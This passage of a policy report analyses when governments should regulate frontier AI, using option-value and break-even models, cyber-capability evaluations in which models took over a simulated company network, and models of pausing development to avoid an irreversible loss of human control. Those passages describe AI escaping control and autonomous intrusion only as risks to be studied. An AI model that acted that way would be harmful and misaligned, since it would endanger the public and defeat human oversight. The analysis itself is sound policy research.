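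The late change also favored companies that had waited. They kept their money and may now be able to follow finished standards, while companies that prepared on time had already spent theirs. If companies expect the next deadline to move too, more of them will wait. That will lower their sunk costs if the deadline does move, but leave fewer of them ready if it doesn't. The EU could have avoided much of this problem by starting the duties a fixed period, such as 12 months, after it published the standards, with a final date in case the standards never appeared.

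## Judging what delay would teach

In Pindyck's two-date model, the government learns in year ten how harmful the pollutant is, and until then the harm builds up slowly. Neither assumption is reliable for frontier AI. The information may come too late to prevent the harm, or the harm itself may be the first good evidence.

### Information has to arrive before the harm

The rule in the first section cost 40 and prevented harm of either 0 or 100, with equal odds. Adopting it at once was worth 10, and waiting to learn the size of the harm was worth 30. Suppose now that the harm, if real, may occur before the government learns its size, and that the rule is useless afterward. If q is the chance that the government learns in time, waiting is worth 30q, so the government should wait only if q is above one-third.

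That chance depends on two speeds. Let i be the yearly rate at which a decisive answer arrives, and h the hazard rate of the harm if the rule is needed. Then

q = i / (i + h).

If the answer takes five years on average and the harm takes ten, q is two-thirds and waiting is worth 20. If the harm takes only two years on average, q is about 29%, waiting is worth 8.6, and the government should act now. (The example ignores discounting.)

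Where the answer comes from also matters. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, distinguishes "lab learning", which needs only time and research, from learning by doing, which needs people to use the technology. Lab tests can show whether a model can break into a computer network, but not how schools will change once every student has an AI tutor, because that depends on how millions of people respond to one another.

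Delaying a rule lets learning by doing continue, because people keep using AI, whereas delaying AI itself stops it. Most economic models in this area are about how fast society should adopt AI, so a finding that adoption should be slow supports early restrictions. The distinction between the two kinds of delay matters less for laws such as California's SB 53, which let developers release AI models without approval. Such laws leave most learning by doing intact, and the incident reports made under them add to it.

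### Why better information can justify less caution

The 1974 irreversibility effect suggests that a government expecting better evidence should be more careful in the meantime. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein found a general condition under which this is true, but the condition does not always hold. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) restates the condition for a product that may be toxic.

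Let J(c, p) be the best expected future outcome if people use an amount c of the product today and hold beliefs p about its danger. Let J_c be the change in that outcome from using slightly more today. Better information spreads beliefs out. For instance, people who would have stayed 75% confident that the product is safe become either 60% or 90% confident. If J_c is concave in p, this lowers its average, so people should use less today, whereas if J_c is convex, they should use more.

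Gollier and colleagues work out when each case applies. In their model, people use c₁ of the product now and c₂ later, and a fraction k of what they use now is still toxic later. Each toxic unit does x of damage, and research reveals something about x before people choose c₂. Their later welfare is

v(c₂ − x(kc₁ + c₂)).

The prospect of research has two effects on c₁. People will be able to use the product when the news is good and avoid it when the news is bad, so they expect to be better off later and have less reason to hold back now. But after good news they will use more of a product that could still prove toxic, and someone who expects to take larger risks later may want a reserve. Economists call the strength of this second motive prudence. Better information leads to more caution today only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion:

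−v‴/v″ > 2(−v″/v′).

For people whose attitude to risk depends only on the percentage they could gain or lose, a single number, γ, measures risk aversion, and the condition becomes γ < 1. Someone with γ equal to 1 thinks a 50% chance of a $50,000 income and a 50% chance of a $200,000 income is as good as a certain $100,000. The condition holds only for people who value that gamble at more than $100,000.

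A numerical example shows the two motives. People will have 100 to spend later. For each unit of the product they use then, they gain 1 if it is safe and lose 1 if it is toxic. They currently think it is 75% likely to be safe, and a study would change that estimate to 90% or 60%, with equal odds.

| | More risk-averse (γ = 2) | Less risk-averse (γ = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Later use without a study | 27 | 80 |
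| Later use after good news | 50 | 98 |
| Later use after bad news | 10 | 38 |
| Average value of an extra dollar later, without a study | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| The same, with a study | 0.89 | 1.15 |

The last two rows compare the dollar's value with what it would be if the product did not exist. Using more today leaves people with less to spend later, so they use less today when a later dollar becomes more valuable. The study therefore makes the less risk-averse group more careful today, because they will stake nearly everything they have after good news. It makes the more risk-averse group slightly less careful, though that group still uses far less of the product overall.

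Gollier and colleagues call their conditions restrictive but plausible, and find that the analysis is basically the same whether or not past use can be undone. Their result supports the precautionary principle only under those conditions. Two regulators who agree on every fact about AI and expect the same research results could still respond to the prospect of those results in opposite ways. This effect did not arise in the earlier examples because the government there was indifferent to risk.

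### Gradual adoption when use is hard to reverse

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy of many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which it does more harm than good everywhere. A sector that is using it by then may be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the technology once

yearly gain > pληL,

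where p is the probability that the technology is disastrous, λ the yearly rate at which a disaster would come to light, η the chance that the sector is stuck with the technology, and L the lasting loss if it is. In their numerical example, p starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%. A sector that adopts at the start therefore has a 0.5% chance per year of a lasting loss.

By Bayes' rule, the 20% probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. As it falls, adoption spreads from the safest sectors to the most dangerous. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, then under the formula the safest sectors start adopting after about 18 years, and full adoption takes about 40. If the new technology grows by 3.8%, the safest sectors start after about 9 years, but full adoption takes almost 60.

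A better technology therefore spreads more slowly in the end, partly because damage in the model rises with capability. Another reason is that growth of 3.8% nearly cancels the 4% discount rate, so harm in the distant future counts almost in full, while a few years' delay sacrifices little value.

The result depends on the assumption that society learns about the technology's safety simply as time passes. For the first 18 years of the slower case, nobody uses the technology, yet society grows more confident that it is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can recognize many misuses before a technology is in wide use. They also acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk.

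The chance of being stuck, η, matters just as much. If η is 10% instead of 50%, full adoption in the slower case takes about 22 years by the same formula. If every sector could always switch back, there would be no reason to wait. Evidence that American businesses can replace Chinese models after months of work suggests that 50% is too high for ordinary commercial use, but it may be too low for published weights.

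### Wider adoption when only use reveals harm

Gans instead assumes that society learns about harm by using AI, and often gets the opposite answer. The model has two periods. Each unit of AI use brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, also causes damage d, which is larger than b. The chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of possible uses that society has adopted, so it rises from zero with no adoption to one with full adoption.

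Without learning, society should adopt AI only if the probability of harm, p, is below b/d. If it can learn and then reverse course, it should adopt AI fully as long as

p ≤ (1 + β)b / (d + βb),

where β is the weight on the second period. With b = 1, d = 4 and β = 0.9, the limit rises from 25% to about 39%. At a 35% chance of harm, the first period loses 0.4 on average, but the chance to continue if AI proves safe is worth 0.585.

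The table gives the best first-period adoption at these values. (The figures come from the payoffs Gans states, because the printed solutions contain algebraic slips.)

| Probability that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

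Irreversible use makes an optimistic government more careful, as in Acemoglu and Lensman. But a slightly pessimistic government should still allow some use, because otherwise it would never find out whether its pessimism was justified. If society can learn in a lab instead, the prospect of learning never speeds up adoption. It has no effect on first-period adoption when use is reversible, and it slows adoption by an optimistic government when use is irreversible.

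The argument for learning by doing is strongest for harms that society can survive while it learns, such as the job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats Gans has in mind. If the damage is 100 times the benefit instead of four times, the limit on p falls from 39% to about 2%, even when society can reverse course. Damage that ended the experiment altogether would leave no second period in which to use what society had learned.

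### Testing on a limited group before release

A government that is still learning about a system can also choose how many people use it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), a regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system to everyone or must test it on a limited number of users. After the test, the regulator either approves the system or orders the developer to withdraw it.

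The chance of learning anything from a test depends on the number of users. If κ users are enough to guarantee an answer, testing on n users gives one with probability (n/κ)^α, where α is between 0 and 1. If κ is 1 million and α is ½, 10,000 users give a 10% chance of an answer and 250,000 give a 50% chance. With α still at ½, doubling the benefit of the information relative to the cost of exposing one more person quadruples the best number of test users, up to κ.

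Guerreiro and colleagues explain why the regulator should set the sample size instead of taxing developers for the harm they do. They assume that developers are more optimistic than society about that harm. A developer who expects to do little damage expects to pay little tax, so it releases too much too soon. To correct for this, the regulator would have to know what the developer really believes, but developers would gain by pretending to be more worried than they are. Limits on testing and release avoid this problem. More than 50 financial regulators already use a similar approach, called a regulatory sandbox, which lets firms try new products on a small group of customers.

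Their result depends on the regulator being able to reverse the first release completely. That is realistic for a model on a developer's own servers but not for open weights, so any test of an open-weight model has to come before its weights are published. The result also depends on a small sample being informative. A test with ordinary users may reveal common problems, but if one user in a million would try to build a weapon, a test on 10,000 people has only a 1% chance of including such a person. Red-teaming, in which experts look for dangerous uses, addresses this weakness, and Guerreiro and colleagues treat it as a form of testing.

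No single model suits every AI harm. Lab learning and testing before release suit dangerous capabilities, because experts can look for them without exposing the public. Gans's model suits effects on schools and jobs, which appear only with wide use and develop slowly enough for a government to respond. In an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the only way to address AI's risks is "to ship product and learn". That is good advice for effects on schools and jobs but poor advice for dangerous capabilities.

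### Holding the option to regulate

In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) applies the theory of options to AI bills. Rinehart argues that a widening gap between technology and the law, a common worry, is often a reason to wait, because a legislature that has not passed a bill keeps the option to pass it later with better information. Any assessment of a new rule, in Rinehart's view, should include the value of this option.

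The argument is the same as Pindyck's about sunk costs. It is correct, but the essay does not count what a regulator can lose by waiting. Someone who holds an option on a share misses the dividends until they exercise it, and large enough dividends can justify exercising early. Similarly, a regulator who waits misses the chance to prevent lasting harm in the meantime, and enough of that harm can justify regulating early.

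Rinehart has two replies to the objection that harm may come first. One is that the United States already has many ways to deal with AI, including consumer protection law, product recalls and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on it. These tools can limit repeated harms, such as fraud or discrimination, because early cases expose the problem and enforcement can stop later ones. They are much weaker against a single mass-casualty attack, because most are used after someone has been hurt.

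The other reply is that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". Early detection helps if people still have time to respond. But someone has to test the models and report what they find, and much of what SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require is reporting of this kind. Rinehart's argument is therefore stronger against rules that force companies to buy expensive safeguards than against rules that produce information. The essay also does not describe what evidence would justify ending the wait, and without such a criterion a government could keep postponing regulation until it is too late for it to help.

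### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, also want to avoid early overregulation, but they would spend heavily on preparing to regulate. They make four assumptions:

- AI as important as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
- Governments will eventually have to oversee a technology with such military importance.
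- Building the ability to oversee it will take years.

If all four hold, a government that waits to prepare until the danger is obvious will be too late. Winter and Bullock therefore recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, government testing, better security for model weights and much higher spending on expert staff. They would also let agencies update legal definitions. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

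They expect these measures to cost taxpayers money but barely slow innovation. Some of their estimates are optimistic. They describe a proposed federal reporting rule as one email every few months from each of about five companies, but the Commerce Department expected it to take each company about 333 hours a year. Even 333 hours is a small burden for a frontier developer.

Preparation is valuable because it shortens the time between learning that a rule is needed and having it in force. In the table, the rule again costs 40 and a decisive answer again takes five years on average. Adopting a rule that is ready today is worth 10.

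| Average time until the harm, if the rule is needed | Waiting, with a rule in force at once after the answer | Six months after | Three years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20.0 | 19.0 | 14.8 |
| 2 years | 8.6 | 6.7 | 1.9 |

A prepared government can wait at little extra risk if the harm is likely to be slow. If the harm is likely to be fast, preparation makes waiting much less bad, but acting now is still better. Preparation speeds up the answer only if the government also uses its new staff and reports to look for it, so testing and reporting are the most valuable parts of the proposal.

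Winter and Bullock concede that preparation may no longer be enough if very capable AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but they do not say how a government would recognize that point. They decline to recommend broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them, though they acknowledge that the classic catastrophes would require fast executive action. Their plan therefore protects better against dangers with a year or two of warning than against those with a few weeks.

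Some critics fear that an agency with more power will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock answer that elected officials should supervise the agency closely. A similar concern arises in Pindyck's model, where early action is worth less if the government would not repeal an unnecessary rule. An agency with a strong interest in keeping its own rules would not change them, even if it had good information and learned from it.

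### How fast capability is growing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the clearest example of a government investing in lab learning, and its cyber tests show how hard it is to keep up. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), researchers tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had followed good security practice and had not planted any way to break in.

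GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in a UK cybersecurity test in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts it completed. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building the network, and that the fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

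The models had an easier task than a real attacker would. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do but weaker evidence of what criminals could achieve with the public versions.

For a regulator, the jump from no successes to complete success is as important as the result. A law requiring stronger safeguards once a model beat Zero Energy would have given no warning, because no model had partly succeeded first. Now that two models succeed every time, the test can no longer measure further progress. AISI's previous network required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. When Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April 2026, it succeeded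 in only 3 of 10 attempts, AISI reported.

AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, counted in hours of expert work. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If a government waits two years, tasks would become 8 times as long at the first rate and about 34 times as long at the second. A plan based on the November estimate would have been badly out of date by February.

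Progress in training also appears to have sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published how well 13 of its models predict unseen text from its own code, before the later training that turns them into assistants. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, one year of recent progress would have taken about seven years.

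This pace may not last. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this kind of training for two years and that the delayed progress then arrived at once. Broader measures of capability do not show the same acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this difference, that models vary in how well they use longer outputs. A regulator should therefore not assume that general capability is now improving seven times faster. But experts disagreed about the speed of progress even when they had the figures, which is a reason to doubt that a few more years will settle the matter.

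### How fast governments are learning

Governments have learned a good deal about what models can do. AISI, founded in 2023, says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. It found out what GPT-6.2 Astra could do to a company network without waiting for a real attack. Lab testing answers this kind of question within months.

The evidence that would settle the case for a rule is arriving more slowly. A regulator needs to know how often people try to misuse these models, how often safeguards stop them, and whether those who are stopped then succeed with another model. California's first annual summary of incidents is due in January 2027 and New York's a year later. If cyber capability keeps doubling every 4.7 months, the tasks models can complete will become almost six times as long between one annual summary and the next, so evidence about incidents will always describe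 models well behind the newest ones.

The two kinds of evidence also favor different decisions. Tests mostly reveal new dangers, so they tend to make early action look right in hindsight. The evidence that would justify having waited is that capable models are in wide use and serious harm remains rare. This takes years to become convincing, and a year of little serious harm from today's models is weak evidence about much more capable ones. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument that such years are reassuring assumes that the kind of danger doesn't change while society watches.

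Some developers have proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities until understanding catches up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests that companies use prediction error as a shared measure of progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the idea as a commitment by each company not to cross a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a certain milestone. In the earlier formula, this would lower h instead of raising i, and so improve the chance that the answer comes first. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the aim but points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became considerably more dangerous.

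## Running the comparison for frontier AI

A government that cannot wait for a decisive answer about AI can use a simplified version of Pindyck's two-date model to work out how dangerous AI would have to be for early regulation to be worthwhile. The calculation below is an illustration made for this report, not a published estimate, and all its inputs are assumptions.

The government can adopt a frontier rule today or decide in T years, when it will learn whether AI is dangerous. The probability that it is dangerous is p. If it is, there is a chance h each year of a catastrophe that costs L. The rule costs K, and the government can recover a share φ of that by repealing it. While in force, the rule reduces h by a share e. At a discount rate of r, a dollar paid in year T is worth d = exp(−rT) today.

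| | AI proves dangerous | AI proves safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Act now** | Pay K today and face a reduced hazard from the start | Pay K today and recover φK in year T |
| **Wait** | Face the full hazard until year T, then pay K | Pay nothing |

If AI is dangerous, the rule will be in force after year T whether regulators act now or wait. The benefit of acting now is therefore only the harm it prevents during the wait, which is p·e·h·T·L on average.

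Acting now costs K for certain. Waiting costs K only if AI proves dangerous, and the payment comes later, so its expected value today is p·d·K. A government that acted now also gets φK back if AI proves safe, which is worth (1 − p)·φ·d·K today. Acting now is better if

p·e·h·T·L > K[1 − p·d − (1 − p)·φ·d].

Let K be $2 billion, p and e both 10%, T two years, r 4% and L $10 trillion. If none of the cost is recoverable, the right side is $1.82 billion. At a hazard of 1% a year, the left side is $2 billion, so the government should act now. The two sides are equal at a hazard of about 0.91% a year. If half the cost is recoverable, the break-even hazard falls to 0.49%. (The formula does not discount the harm during the wait, which makes these figures about 4% too low.)

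The rule passes an ordinary cost-benefit test at any hazard above about 0.08%. Between 0.08% and 0.91%, the rule is worth having but the government should wait, because it has a 90% chance of learning that it can avoid the cost altogether.

### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves φ at zero unless it says otherwise.

| Change | Break-even hazard if AI is dangerous |
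|---|---|
| None | 0.91% a year |
| Half or all of the cost is recoverable | 0.49% or 0.08% |
| Discount rate of 2% or 6% | 0.90% or 0.91% |
| Answer arrives after 5 years or 1 year | 0.37% or 1.8% |
| Cost of $0.2 billion or $20 billion | 0.09% or 9.1% |
| Probability of danger of 50% or 1% | 0.11% or 9.9% |
| Rule removes 50% or 1% of the hazard | 0.18% or 9.1% |
| Loss of $100 trillion or $1 trillion | 0.09% or 9.1% |
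| Rule also forgoes $5 billion of benefits a year | 5.9% |

The probability of danger, the effectiveness of the rule and the size of the loss matter most, because informed people disagree about each by a factor of ten or more. The recoverable share can change the answer by at most a factor of about twelve.

The discount rate had a large effect in Pindyck's examples, and it affects this comparison too, though indirectly, through L. If a catastrophe would cost $400 billion a year forever, L is $10 trillion at a discount rate of 4% but $20 trillion at 2%, which lowers the break-even hazard to 0.45%.

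Forgone benefits of $5 billion a year add $10 billion to the cost of acting two years early, over five times the cost that comes from K. Most of the objection to such a rule is therefore about an ordinary cost and has little to do with irreversibility. At a hazard of 1%, waiting is better once forgone benefits reach $92 million a year. In the earlier example of a model worth $1.2 billion a year to its users, a delay of less than one month would lose that much.

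The 5.9% also assumes that the government repeals the rule if AI proves safe. If the government never repeals it, the benefits forgone after year two are worth another $104 billion on average, and the break-even hazard rises to 58% a year. The likelihood of repeal can therefore matter more than the danger when deciding whether to adopt a rule that holds back useful AI.

A cheap rule can pass the comparison even if it does little. For example, a reporting requirement that costs $100 million, 90% of it recoverable, and removes only 1% of the hazard would have a break-even hazard of 0.08%. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that requiring developers to register large systems with the government has little downside, but that any rule restricting how they may deploy a model needs careful cost-benefit analysis. Registration doesn't prevent accidents by itself, but it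 helps the government see what developers are building, which may bring a decisive answer about the hazard sooner.

### When the possible loss is enormous

Ten trillion dollars is about a third of annual US output. If a regulator values preventing one death at $10 million, the same sum equals a million deaths. Human extinction would be far worse. If L is a thousand times larger, the break-even hazard falls to 0.0009% a year, or about 1 in 110,000. Compliance costs then hardly matter, and almost any proposed rule seems to pass.

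That conclusion holds only if the rule reduces the hazard on average. Suppose a rule has a 60% chance of removing 10% of the hazard and a 40% chance of adding 15% to it, perhaps because it lets a less careful rival take the lead. These effects cancel out on average, so no value of L can justify the rule. If the rule were slightly worse, a larger L would strengthen the case against it. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* describes regulation, like the technologies it governs, as a mixture of reduced risks and new harms.

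A large L also strengthens the case for every other way of reducing the danger, including research subsidies and better security at government laboratories. A regulator who believes the loss could be enormous should therefore spend less effort estimating L or K and more checking whether the rule works and whether the same money would reduce the danger more if spent elsewhere.

Smaller catastrophes, by contrast, make early action harder to justify. The property-damage threshold in California's SB 53 is only $1 billion. If L is $1 billion and the other inputs stay the same, incidents would have to happen about 91 times a year in the dangerous case to justify acting early. Harms of that size could justify a cheap rule, but not one that costs $2 billion and prevents a tenth of them.

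### Deciding without agreed probabilities

Nobody has measured p or h, the formula's most important inputs, so critics may fairly question what the formula adds. Break-even analysis is one response. The analyst calculates the value of an unknown input at which the decision would change, then asks whether the true value is likely to be higher or lower. Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, consider this method alongside real options and the precautionary principle.

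People who disagree widely about p can still agree on the decision, because p and h affect it mostly through their product, the overall yearly chance of catastrophe. The break-even value of that product is between about 0.05% and 0.1% whether p is 1%, 10% or 50%.

Published forecasts fall within that range or above it. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites a 2022 estimate by the group Samotsvety Forecasting of a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.37% a year, well above break-even. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with median probabilities of 5% to 10%, which would be about 0.07% to 0.14% a year if they also covered the period up to 2100. These figures would justify a rule that also forgoes $5 billion of benefits a year only if L were larger than $10 trillion, as it surely would be for a permanent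 loss of control.

The weakest step in this comparison is the assumption that the danger is spread evenly up to 2100. A two-year wait adds very little risk if almost all of the danger lies twenty years ahead, but the average greatly understates the risk of waiting if the danger is concentrated in the next two years. Break-even analysis shows that the timing of the danger matters more than its total, though it does not settle the disagreement over that timing.

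A regulator can estimate some hazards more directly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends expected harm as the basic measure for misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its method breaks each kind of misuse into representative scenarios and separates the harm that would happen without AI from the harm AI adds. It then uses indicators such as benchmark scores to estimate how much a given model adds. This could produce a defensible value of h × L for cyberattacks, which leave a record of past losses. No comparable record exists for a loss of human control. The paper treats automated AI research separately from misuse.

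Another reply is to choose without using probabilities. An article in Lawfare recommends a "maximin" strategy for AI, which means choosing the policy whose worst case is least bad. A different approach is to minimize the largest possible regret, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have been with full knowledge. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret across different assumptions about how well safety research works.

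In the illustration, a government that acts now and finds that AI is safe regrets the whole $2 billion. One that waits and finds that AI is dangerous regrets two years of preventable harm, minus the roughly $0.15 billion it saved by paying later. These regrets are equal at a hazard of 0.11%, so minimax regret favors acting now at any hazard above that. Under maximin, the government looks only at the dangerous case, where acting now is better at any hazard above 0.008%.

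| Way of deciding | Act now if the hazard exceeds | Gives the same answer as assuming that |
|---|---|---|
| Best average result, with p at 10% | 0.91% a year | AI has a 10% chance of being dangerous |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 0.11% | AI has a 50% chance of being dangerous |
| Maximin | 0.008% | AI is certainly dangerous |

Methods that avoid probabilities therefore do not avoid the disagreement, because using one amounts to choosing p. They also still need a value for h, because the maximin row compares average losses in the dangerous case. A stricter maximin would compare the single worst outcomes. A rule that removes only a tenth of the hazard would add compliance costs while leaving the catastrophe possible, so the stricter test would count against it. The argument for early action is much stronger for a rule that would prevent the worst case than for one that makes it slightly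 less likely.

### The legal argument over precaution

Lawyers have had a similar debate about the precautionary principle. McGinnis (2022), in *The Folly of Regulating against AI’s Existential Threat*, sees an overwhelming case against regulating AI for existential risks at present. The chapter makes several arguments, which correspond to different parts of the formula:

- Regulators cannot tell which lines of research are dangerous, so a rule would hold back useful work without removing much risk. This means a low e and large forgone benefits.
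- The danger is neither imminent nor probable, which means a low h during the wait and a low p.
- A national rule could help hostile countries overtake democracies, which could make e negative.
- An international rule would not solve this, because no government can reliably check what research goes on inside another country.

McGinnis would postpone regulation until regulators know more and meanwhile subsidize the development of AI that poses no existential threat, which would also build up knowledge of the dangers. Postponing regulation follows the option-value argument for waiting, and the subsidies are a way to shorten T.

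Druzin and colleagues reply that this kind of cost-benefit analysis is the wrong test for a possible catastrophe. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an influential statement of the precautionary principle, applies the principle to "cost-effective measures". A measure is cost-effective if it is the cheapest way to achieve a given aim, whether or not the aim is worth the cost.

They also point out that critics of precaution often rely on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who warned in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle would be paralyzing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". But Sunstein made an exception for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. For these, he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" with a large margin of safety, while still asking regulators to choose the least costly means.

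This is a good answer to the claim that the danger is too speculative to act on. The claim that the danger is not imminent has also weakened since 2022, because AI models can now take over a simulated company network unaided, at least when nobody is defending it. But the reply does not address McGinnis's argument about effectiveness. A measure that does not reduce the danger is never cost-effective, and a margin of safety does not help if regulators restrict the wrong research. Since 2022, lawmakers have partly avoided this problem by requiring developers to test and report on their models instead of banning particular lines of research.

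The law is also less settled than the argument for an international duty requires. Druzin and colleagues describe a strong reading of the precautionary principle, which obliges states to act, and a weaker one, which only justifies states that choose to act. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated precaution as part of a state's duty of due diligence. But a World Trade Organization panel had noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as a general principle of international law.

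Some lawyers would go further and make developers prove that a product is safe before release. Druzin and colleagues find this logical for AI, because developers hold most of the information, but concede that it lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof this way in a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay. In the illustration, this shift would mean setting p at 100% until a developer showed otherwise.

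AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) objects to precaution on different grounds, arguing that risk-management frameworks based on the principle suited older AI systems but fit large language models poorly. It favors rules for specific applications. Such rules can work for uses like lending or medical advice, but they would not address a model that escapes control inside the company that built it, before it has been applied to anything.

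### Imperfect answers and hurried rules

The illustration assumes that the government learns the truth in two years. More realistically, it would get a study that might be wrong. This makes waiting less attractive, because even after waiting, the government might leave dangerous AI unregulated after a false reassurance or impose an unnecessary rule after a false alarm.

Suppose the study is equally reliable whether AI is dangerous or safe, the government decides once after reading it, the rule lasts indefinitely, and none of the compliance cost can be recovered.

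| How often the study is right | Break-even hazard if AI is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.91% a year |
| 95% of the time | 0.60% |
| 80% of the time | 0.25% |
| It gives no information | 0.08% |

At a hazard of 0.91%, the government has no reason to wait for a study that is right 80% of the time, because it would adopt the rule whatever the study found. Even if the study found AI safe, the chance of danger would still be 2.7%, and the rule is worth its cost whenever that chance is above about 1.3%. A study would have to be right at least 89% of the time to change the decision. Further studies in later years would restore some of the value of waiting.

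A rule can also affect how soon we learn about AI's harms. If those harms are discovered only through use, as in Gans's learning-by-doing model, restricting use would delay that learning.

Waiting may lead to a worse rule as well as a later one. Legislators often act after a scare, when they have little time and are under strong public pressure. If a rule passed then costs five times as much, the break-even hazard falls from 0.91% to 0.54%. If the rule costs the same but is permanently half as effective, the hazard falls to 0.14%. The later rule's effectiveness matters more than its cost, because a weak rule would leave people less protected for as long as it lasted.

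Early rules can also be badly designed, because regulators know less when they write them. If a rule written today is only half as effective until the government improves it in year two, the break-even hazard doubles to 1.8%. Whether an early or a late rule is more likely to be badly designed depends on what the government does while it waits. The preparation Winter and Bullock recommend would help, because officials who have already drafted and tested a rule are less likely to write a bad one after a scare.

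### Pauses when safety research may not work

In the illustration, the rule removes a fixed share of the hazard, and the only thing to learn is whether AI is dangerous. Gan assumes it is dangerous and asks what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research is. Gan's model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control.

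A developer divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that protects people from every later model:

monthly hazard = (danger from the current model + danger from the latest advance) × exp(−S).

The danger from the current model accumulates for as long as the model exists, while the danger from an advance depends on how much capability increases, not how quickly. Slowing down gives researchers more time to learn, but it also exposes people to each model for longer.

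Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and stresses that they are judgments, not estimates. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan assumes that a year's pause with ordinary safety research reduces that chance to 40%, and uses this assumption to set the "fitted" productivity of safety research.

The regulator wants to make two promises: a ceiling on the monthly hazard of about 4.9%, and a deadline under which no advance comes more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival cannot catch up. Without safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous for the ceiling. If a is productivity as a fraction of the fitted value, then even with all computing power devoted to safety, the developer needs at least

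17.2/a months

to learn enough. The deadline allows 30. If productivity might be below 0.57 of the fitted value, no rule can guarantee both promises.

One policy that can fulfill both promises is for the developer to use all its computing power for safety research for 12 months, then follow its original development path a year late. Its computing power will have quadrupled by then, so development takes only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to more safety research. This policy fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not show whether any rule would work.

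At a productivity of 0.69, this policy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator can rule out productivity lower than the fitted estimate, a milder version with 7.5 months of learning also leaves a risk of 8%, and customers lose only 4.1% of the five-year value.

Gan also compares pausing early with pausing late. A month's pause reduces all the danger still ahead, but adds a month of exposure to the current model. At the start, the remaining danger is large and the current model is fairly safe. With ordinary safety research, a short pause stops being worthwhile just before month 16. A 12-month pause at the start that moves research computing to safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe to 15%, and no later start does better.

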